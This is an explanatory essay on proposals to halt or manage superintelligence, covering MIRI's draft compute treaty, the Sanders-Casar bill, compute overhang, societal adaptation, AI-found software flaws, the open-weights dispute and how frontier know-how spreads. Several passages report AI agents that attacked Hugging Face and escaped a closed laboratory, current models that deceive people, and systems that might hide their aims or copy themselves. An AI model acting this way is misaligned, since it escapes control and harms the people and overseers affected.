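| Training run | What the agreement requires |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | A report with the code, data and expected compute, then approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The Technical Body monitors the run and can pause it. |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
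| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The Technical Body could authorise some specialised training runs, such as those for medicine. People could keep using existing models, but the limit on training compute for new ones is low. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better methods will make models trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

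To enforce these limits, intelligence agencies and police would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, however small their share of the total.

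Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. At first they would need continuing physical access, mainly to tell whether a facility is running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking and allow more kinds of use. A facility would have to shut down if its operators could not show what its chips were doing.

The 16-chip limit works much better against secret frontier-scale training than against small secret experiments. If an H100 sustains roughly 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 in about a week, so the owner of a small unregistered cluster could easily do runs that legally require monitoring.

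Each country could request inspections at short notice and would also use its own intelligence services to check on the other. A member accused of a violation would have five days to respond. If the Council confirmed the violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

States outside the agreement would face controls on chips and chipmaking machines, followed by sanctions if they worked towards superintelligence. The agreement also recognises a last-resort right to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The attackers would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop once the work stopped. The Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Members must assist or not impede reasonable measures, but they are not obliged to attack anyone.

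The proposed halt has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. Development would then continue in a single project under global monitoring. A country could leave earlier with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

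Scher and his co-authors concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, so they propose reaching one in stages. The United States and China would first promise each other not to use AI against critical infrastructure, and each would track the chips within its own borders. They would then tell each other about major training runs and test verification methods together before negotiating binding limits.

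### Why it restricts research as well as chips

A limit on compute alone would gradually become less effective as methods improved. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers once they became powerful enough to matter, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could undermine the treaty with little warning. A third danger is an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less compute.

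The agreement would restrict research into training methods that bring AI closer to superintelligence or sharply reduce the compute it needs. It would also restrict research into training spread across many locations and into designing and making more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would review some of this work and ban the rest. Countries could not carry out banned research, help with it or share the results. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue.

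This would greatly restrict scientific freedom. A researcher who found a way to train the same model with a third of the compute could not publish the method or show it to a colleague abroad. Efficiency is also a common goal in computer science, so the rule would affect many people who have no interest in superintelligence. The authors call research bans controversial and "normally a bad idea", and admit that theirs may have to be fairly broad within AI. One precedent is the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is classified as soon as someone produces it.

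To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, gather intelligence and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Proponents think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument has weakened since 2025. If AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, as Amodei reports, a secret project needs fewer skilled people, although it still needs chips to run those systems.

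Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious difficulties for any long halt. He thinks a government could enforce a research ban fairly well at home, as governments already do with some work on chemical and biological weapons. Making sure that a rival state has no secret programme is much harder. A surveillance system strong enough to give that assurance would be "extremely scary in itself" and much more intrusive than counting chips.

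Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could reliably prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, and perhaps for considerably longer, though he doubts it could do so for decades. A few years might be enough for people who, like him, hope that AI systems can speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic advocates of a halt, would need a longer one, which would be harder to maintain. They want to use the time to make humans more intelligent, so that smarter researchers can solve alignment, and Carlsmith expects any approach that relies on biological brains to take more than a decade.

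### The 2025 statement and the Sanders-Casar bill

The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, is much shorter than MIRI's treaty. It calls for a ban on development that would end only with scientific consensus and public support. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement has no legal force and sets a goal without specifying thresholds or inspections, which such different people would find harder to agree on.

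In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law that would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a system for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

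The bill defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

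Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits. This is a strong objection to the wording, since developers report that current models sometimes deceive people. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but nobody yet knows how to remove deception reliably. A compute threshold like MIRI's is cruder, but it lets a company know before training whether a run is legal.

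Some supporters of regulation also think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long wanted a federal AI agency and would accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. By MIRI's own estimate, a pause in the United States alone would gain only about six months. The bill would therefore be more useful as a first step towards a treaty than as a substitute for one.

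Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and had not become law by early December. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason.

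### Chips and ideas that pile up

Critics of a halt worry about a compute overhang. Factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better methods while nobody was allowed to train larger models. When the halt ended, a developer could use all the new chips and methods at once and skip several generations of AI. Without the halt, those generations would have arrived one at a time, and people would have learned something from each.

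The size of the jump depends on what the halt restricts. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. After four years, a developer could train a model with about 1,300 times the effective compute (6^4). If research limits held the gain from methods to 1.5-fold a year, the figure would be 81. If the stock of chips also stopped growing, it would be about 5. Capping only the size of training runs therefore creates the largest overhang, while MIRI's limits on research and on more efficient chips would shrink it.

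Governments could also release the overhang slowly, by raising the threshold in steps. Carlsmith favours this kind of arrangement, with safety standards for each new level of capability, over a single pause after which the race resumes. But somebody would have to approve each step. Inside one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. An international body would have staff from rival states, so an American developer would expect its methods to reach China soon after it submitted them. Those methods could help any secret Chinese project. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would review sensitive data in person at the developer's site, which would make copying harder, but they could still remember what they had read.

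Countries could manage a planned end to the agreement. The greater danger is that it collapses and every country rushes to use its chips in the middle of a crisis. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might break out of the agreement quickly, because their plan leaves existing chips in use. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of a faster breakout so that people can keep using today's AI.

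### Whether development would restart

A different worry is that a halt would end AI progress for good. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post from the end of November, wolajacy (2026) argues that Moore's law and investment drive AI forward. Moore's law is the long-running trend by which chips get more powerful for their price, while investment depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would scare away investors, who would be hard to win back, so it would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress.

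According to the post, a future without superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had rejected this kind of worry three weeks earlier. She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that promises so much. She compares the worry to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

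Grace has the better argument about "never", but the post has a point about delay. If Moore's law halved the cost of computing every two years, the cost would fall a hundredfold in about 13 years, and a training run that now depends on enthusiasm from nervous investors would need only an ordinary budget. An AI winter might therefore last a decade or more, but it would be unlikely to last for ever. MIRI's treaty makes the worry more serious because it would also restrict more efficient AI chips, slowing the fall in costs that would revive development.

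The treaty's voting rules could also delay a restart. Ending the halt would presumably count as a fundamental change, which needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block it. The other country could still withdraw, but that might restart the race. However, investors' fears and the overhang partly offset each other, because if funding for chips and research falls, less of both will accumulate.

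A long delay has a downside even if development restarts. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today, all of whom risk dying before a safe superintelligence can bring medical benefits. Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years at most would serve their interests. Carlsmith objects that leaving out future generations is a glaring omission, and also thinks Bostrom's figure for the yearly risk of death is too high.

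Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, and let *b* be the yearly chance of dying from something that safe superintelligence would have prevented. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers *p* by more than about *b*(1 − *p*). Carlsmith puts *b* at 0.75 per cent for an individual alive today. For civilization, where *b* is the yearly risk of a different existential catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, he puts it at 0.1 per cent.

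Suppose five years of research would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, or two percentage points a year. That delay would easily pass both tests. Suppose the next 20 years would then cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, or a quarter of a point a year. Civilization would still gain from waiting, but people alive today would not, by this measure. The right length for a halt therefore depends on how quickly research makes AI safer and how much weight future generations get. A 10 per cent risk cannot by itself justify a halt of any length, because if research stopped making progress, waiting would add danger without reducing the risk from AI.

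### Who controls the halt

At a panel on advanced AI in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur on the same panel, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

That description fits a worldwide ban on AI research better than it fits monitoring of large data centres. Most people would never own enough chips to fall under MIRI's registration rule. The treaty would affect researchers much more, through interviews and limits on what they could share. Surveillance could also spread if better methods made smaller clusters dangerous and governments lowered the thresholds in response.

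Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. A national regulator can allow or halt development without controlling the technology, just as an aviation authority can certify aircraft without building any. No such neutral authority exists between great powers, so an international halt may push countries towards a single joint AI project, or towards letting one dominant country impose the rules by force. Carlsmith finds the second possibility especially dangerous, even if the dominant country is a democracy.

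MIRI's treaty avoids rule by a single country, but it gives two governments a veto over what everyone else may build. MIRI says that more states may join the Council, but also that the two founders may remain its only members. One founder is an authoritarian state, and the other, the United States, would give up its technological lead. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have often been too unwilling to admit that this is a real drawback, because a permanent dictatorship with superintelligence would also be a catastrophe.

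Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a private company built superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give societies time to decide who should control it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers and joint control would leave less room for abuse.

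The comparison is strongest against people who expect alignment to succeed, since only an obedient superintelligence would give its makers such power. MIRI expects present methods to fail, in which case the main benefit of a halt is survival. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, which would end their powers on a fixed date unless governments renewed them. But a fixed date would also make it easy for any country that wanted to resume the race to leave, and MIRI's draft has no sunset clause.

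## The case for accepting the spread and strengthening defences

Careful builders and advocates of a halt both want to control who has the most powerful AI. A third group expects such control to fail before long and would rather use the remaining time to strengthen society's defences. Its members agree that know-how is spreading and costs are falling, but they don't accept that the only options are building first and stopping. If better defences could make the spread tolerable, nobody would have to win a race or inspect every large data centre.

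### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave this view its central idea. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or release an engineered virus, that some people would try, and that nobody can reliably stop them yet. But she disagrees with the many people in AI safety who conclude that governments must therefore keep dangerous models out of most hands indefinitely. She thinks a serious attempt to do so would fail and would damage freedom.

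Toner's reason is that a policy can target either the frontier or a fixed capability. Training a frontier model always takes enormous computing power, so governments can watch the few who have it. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, gets cheaper to achieve every year after somebody first reaches it. Toner compares this to nuclear bombs needing less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

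The fall in cost takes time, however. Toner calls the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when bad actors can get it an adaptation buffer. During this period, infrastructure operators can improve their security and software companies can build the newest models into their defensive tools. Governments can defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and paying for vaccines that work against many viruses.

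If defenders need more time to prepare than the buffer provides, society is exposed for the difference. Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends, by delaying open releases and forecasting capabilities earlier. Money and staff can shorten the time defenders need.

Slowing frontier development can leave defenders less time to prepare. If a leading company reaches a capability three months late and open-weight developers reach it when they would have anyway, defenders lose three months. It would help them more if the company trained the model on time, gave them access and held back the public release.

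### What adaptation involves

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most policy for advanced AI addresses the first two links. Adaptation takes those as given and addresses the other three, much as climate adaptation deals with warming that emission cuts fail to prevent.

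Bernardi and his co-authors divide defences into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can hide its employees' contact details to make the attempt harder (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open the files, so the attempt is more likely to fail (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so a successful thief has less to sell (remedy). The table applies these categories to the two threats that come up most often, using measures suggested by Bernardi, his co-authors and Toner.

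| Step | Attacks on computer systems | Engineered viruses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance | Detect intruders early and prosecute them across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | Find and fix flaws before attackers use them | Detect outbreaks early and distribute protective equipment |
| Remedy | Keep backup power in hospitals and rehearse restarting the grid | Expand production of vaccines and treatments |

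Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, but warn that it can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and the time between an AI capability first appearing and becoming widely available is unlikely to be that long.

### A model that finds software flaws

The best test of Toner's idea so far began in April 2026. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company thought nobody had safeguards strong enough for a public release, so it first gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. After a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times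 as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Finding a software flaw does not make anyone safer until somebody confirms it, writes a patch and gets users to install it. These steps are now the slow part. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and several asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. If maintainers wrote all those patches in the seven months after April, they fixed about 90 flaws a month, and the other 4,458 would take roughly four years at that rate. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches and sent many reports without an independent check. But its models had also found more than 30,000 other possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed.

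Open-weight models caught up much sooner than that. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had estimated that they were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well in simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Kimi refused none of the hacking tasks, so the testers did not have to get around any safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Neither model completed the hardest network.

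The buffer therefore lasted about seven months from Anthropic's announcement, and it may have been shorter in some respects. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how the security company AISLE gave eight other models the code containing one of the flaws used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight spotted it. Their task was much easier because they had been told where to look, but an attacker could write software that feeds a cheap model one piece of code after another.

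Defenders are also slow to use the patches they have. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, attackers exploit a flaw on average less than a day after it becomes public, while organisations typically need 43 days, up from 32, to deal fully with a flaw that attackers are known to be using.

Early access helped, but most of the reported flaws were still unfixed when the head start ended. Supporters of adaptation can answer that governments barely used the time. Companies fixing their own code were much faster than volunteers, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model, so paying maintainers might have reduced the backlog considerably. Aspen Digital wants the US government to give hospitals, utilities and similar organisations AI tools and people who can judge what the tools find.

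In October, researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws, including one in the widely used programming language PHP. Lambert (2026) described the wave in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert, who defends open models, thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working".

### Why restrictions may be brittle

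Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against restricting access in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can get powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open weights. Like Toner, they expect enforcement to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper, and they add that criminals can ignore licences.

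They also think such limits could leave society worse off when they fail. If safety depends on keeping a model's weights secret, one theft can end that protection at once, and people who relied on it will have few other defences ready. When many products use the same few models, an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it in every product that uses it, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions also concentrate power in a few companies, whose employees become the only researchers able to study the best models closely. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, depends on many separate defences, so the others can still work if one fails.

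Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They point out that automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. They admit that earlier changes in security were painful, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites.

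The case for accepting the spread is strongest when damage stays local. An attacker needs to find only one hospital that hasn't updated its software, but other hospitals can keep working while that one recovers. With a contagious pathogen, a single failure could lead to a global disaster, no matter how many other defences held.

Resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is bad at this, and that a president can restrict a company much more easily. This is a problem for their policy, which relies on governments doing work they have so far neglected. They answer that governments will need the same skills for every dangerous technology that comes after AI.

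### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, though British and American government testers found it well behind the newest American models at hacking. Within days, parts of the Trump administration revived plans to discourage American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

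Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several measures that officials had considered the year before. The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Security agencies could publish warnings. The White House could let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

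Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to remove their open-source competitors. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as opposing open models, but by 27 July OpenAI had signed an industry letter defending open weights. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 77 signatory organisations at first and eventually more than 250. Many of them sell chips, hosting or products that become more valuable when good models are free.

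The letter's signatories concede that nobody can control a model after its weights are published. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them concentrates the risk. They ask Washington to avoid premature restrictions and to address unlawful copying through targeted laws. They do not mention China, although the proposed restrictions were aimed at Chinese models.

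An incident that month supported the signatories' point about defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic help. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian state could build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. A ban on business use would not stop cyberattacks or biological attacks either, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

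Amodei repeated his calls for tighter chip controls and for mandatory safety tests of both open and closed models, and asked for action against industrial-scale distillation. He also rejected the signatories' claim that wide access will help defenders more than attackers, and thinks the reverse is at least as likely.

Amodei's objection to the ban is sound, but his tests would have a similar gap, because a Chinese company could still publish a model that American testers would have rejected. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

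The White House did not settle the dispute. Its August framework invites companies to submit closed models for government review before release, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models.

### When defence is slower than attack

Amodei uses biology as his example of a threat that favours attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. If the buffer lasted seven months and defenders needed two years, people would be exposed for 17 months. Software is easier to defend in this respect because a finished patch costs almost nothing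 to copy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making a weapon takes materials, special equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can restrict dangerous materials and screen DNA orders now, and these measures also work against attackers who do not use AI. This is a good answer as long as the practical work stays hard, but it would fail if a model could guide a novice through that work with materials nobody controls. Amodei fears this, though he gives no evidence of how close models are to doing it.

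Some defences can also be ready before the buffer begins. Protective equipment and good systems for detecting outbreaks work even against viruses nobody has seen yet. Toner concedes that a buffer could be too short, or that someone could find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, amid political and economic turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". She still prefers adaptation because she expects an indefinite ban on access to do worse.

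### Systems that nobody controls

Toner does not claim that adaptation would protect people from an AI takeover. Societies have long dealt with criminals and terrorists getting better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. They usually adapt by learning from failures, which requires that people survive those failures and remain in charge.

Bernardi and his co-authors include an example of gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to perform better, until nobody can supervise it effectively. Their suggestions include limiting automation in critical jobs, requiring human approval for important decisions, and removing AI systems that cause harm. These measures could help while the systems still accept being overruled, but they would do much less against a system that hid its aims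 or copied itself to computers elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their approach involves a trade-off. Early warning systems and whistleblower protections help however AI develops, but open releases and more competition could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend open releases and competition cautiously, with governments ready to change course. But a published model cannot be recalled, so a government might discover its mistake too late to correct it.

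They reply that misuse and concentrated power worry them more than superintelligence. They also argue that centralised control encourages companies to give AI systems more autonomy and access to data, which makes losing control more likely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a closed laboratory, so secrecy does not guarantee control. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, whereas no one could shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

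A halt would not make defences unnecessary either. Models that can already find and exploit software flaws would remain on thousands of private computers.

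## How much of the know-how is public

Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few of the people who download it could have made it. Several teams with experienced staff and thousands of chips have used published methods to build models that trail the leaders by roughly four to ten months. Nobody has shown that published methods alone are enough to match the leaders' newest models, and the teams that came closest may also have copied from those models. The argument for building and the argument for a halt both rest on the stronger assumption that many people could make such a model because the recipe is widely known.

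### What developers publish and what they keep

Building a frontier model takes several kinds of know-how, and developers share some of them much more freely than others.

| Part of the know-how | Published | Learned mainly by practice | Kept secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture (the network's design) | Full designs of open-weight models | Which designs still work at a much larger scale | Designs and sizes of the newest closed models |
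| Data preparation | Filtering methods and a few complete datasets | Which mixture of sources makes a model better | Most companies' actual datasets and mixtures |
| Pretraining recipe | Algorithms, typical settings and rules for predicting the gain from more compute | Noticing early that a run is going wrong, and rescuing it | Settings and logs of the newest runs |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithms and some code | Keeping long runs stable, and setting tasks that models cannot cheat on | Most practice tasks and grading programs |
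| Running large clusters | General-purpose software and outlines of some systems | Tracing a fault among thousands of chips | In-house software and records of breakdowns |
| Choosing experiments | Mostly the results of experiments that worked | Most of the skill | Most results of experiments that failed |

The open-source project *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a small example of what people learn by practice. An agent needs a description of every tool it can use. The project's developers found that a simpler text format for these descriptions used 18.5 per cent fewer tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). But real tool descriptions vary so much that the developers had to write and maintain a lot of extra code to convert them all faithfully. They discovered this by building the system, then wrote it down so that new teams could learn it by reading.

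Published comparisons can also save a rival some experiments by showing which method to build first. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways for a model to answer questions using web search. On 196 easy factual questions, letting the model direct its own search won 56 per cent of the comparisons, and supplying it with search results won 22 per cent.

Even so, followers do a great deal of research themselves. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If papers contained everything a developer needed, a follower could skip most of those experiments. Some of the experiments were probably attempts to find something new, so the figures do not measure how much was missing from the papers.

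### What successful teams took from public work

DeepSeek built its V3 model, released in December 2024, on the transformer and the mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Both came from public research. DeepSeek had also developed its own technique, multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's memory of earlier text. On benchmarks that Cloutier, Kan and colleagues chose to represent that period (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026), V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

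A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost of that final run at roughly $5.6 million, excluding all its earlier research and experiments. Somebody copying V3 could avoid part of that research.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, its answer to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason through problems in long steps, but it had kept the method secret. DeepSeek had to work out its own. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. The training algorithm then compares each score with the rest of the group:

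advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. The method saves compute because it doesn't need a second model to predict the first model's score. DeepSeek also described two approaches that failed, so readers could avoid them.

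Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much, though R1 did not quite match o1. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models closed the gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI first released o1.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a better test of whether a published recipe is complete, because the institute released its data and code as well as the weights. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and trained on roughly six trillion tokens, or about 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. But its developers used distillation, and it is far smaller than frontier models.

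Know-how has also reached developers outside the United States and China. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Its developers copied about 2.3 per cent of the parameters from their previous model and trained the rest. They selected 10 trillion tokens from a pool of 20 trillion and built their own system for reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of Korean office work, the score rose from 3.4 for the previous model to 86.8 for this one, about level with a DeepSeek model more than six times as large. The developers were aiming at this kind of work, so the result does not show that they could match DeepSeek on other tasks. Pretraining took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP by the same rule of thumb, just under the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

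The strongest Chinese models of 2026 combine borrowed and original work. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as having 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The model uses DeepSeek's latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a method that Moonshot developed in the other 69. Z.ai released its model anonymously before describing it in *GLM-5* (2026). In an early count, a quarter of the users who guessed its maker thought it was a Claude model.

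These companies already have experience. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and it has released language models since 2021, so its staff have had years to build up tacit knowledge. Newer teams find it harder to do this. The *K2-Horizon* developers wrote their reinforcement learning software from scratch. They also trained separate specialists in different subjects and merged the weights, to avoid spending time getting a single mixed training run to work.

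### Well-funded teams that fell behind

Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and could read everything DeepSeek published. Its Llama models had led open-weight development in 2023 and much of 2024. Cloutier and colleagues say the release of the next generation, Llama 4, ended the momentum R1 had given open models. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. It then hired many researchers, which suggests its managers thought the company lacked experienced people.

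Large training runs have also disappointed elsewhere. Epoch AI suspects that xAI used compute inefficiently when training Grok 3 and Grok 4, and that the Chinese company ByteDance did the same with one of its models. Each of these cases could have causes besides missing know-how, such as poor management or a decision to pursue different goals. Together, they make it unlikely that money, chips and published research are enough for a large training run to succeed.

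Teams without inside knowledge have reproduced major advances. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. They had limited information about the method but knew the problem was solvable. Epoch AI compares this to runners breaking the four-minute mile after somebody else had done it.

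### How far the followers trail

Researchers usually express the gap between leaders and followers in months. They count back from the date a follower released a model to the date a leader first had one at least as good. The result depends heavily on how they measure "as good".

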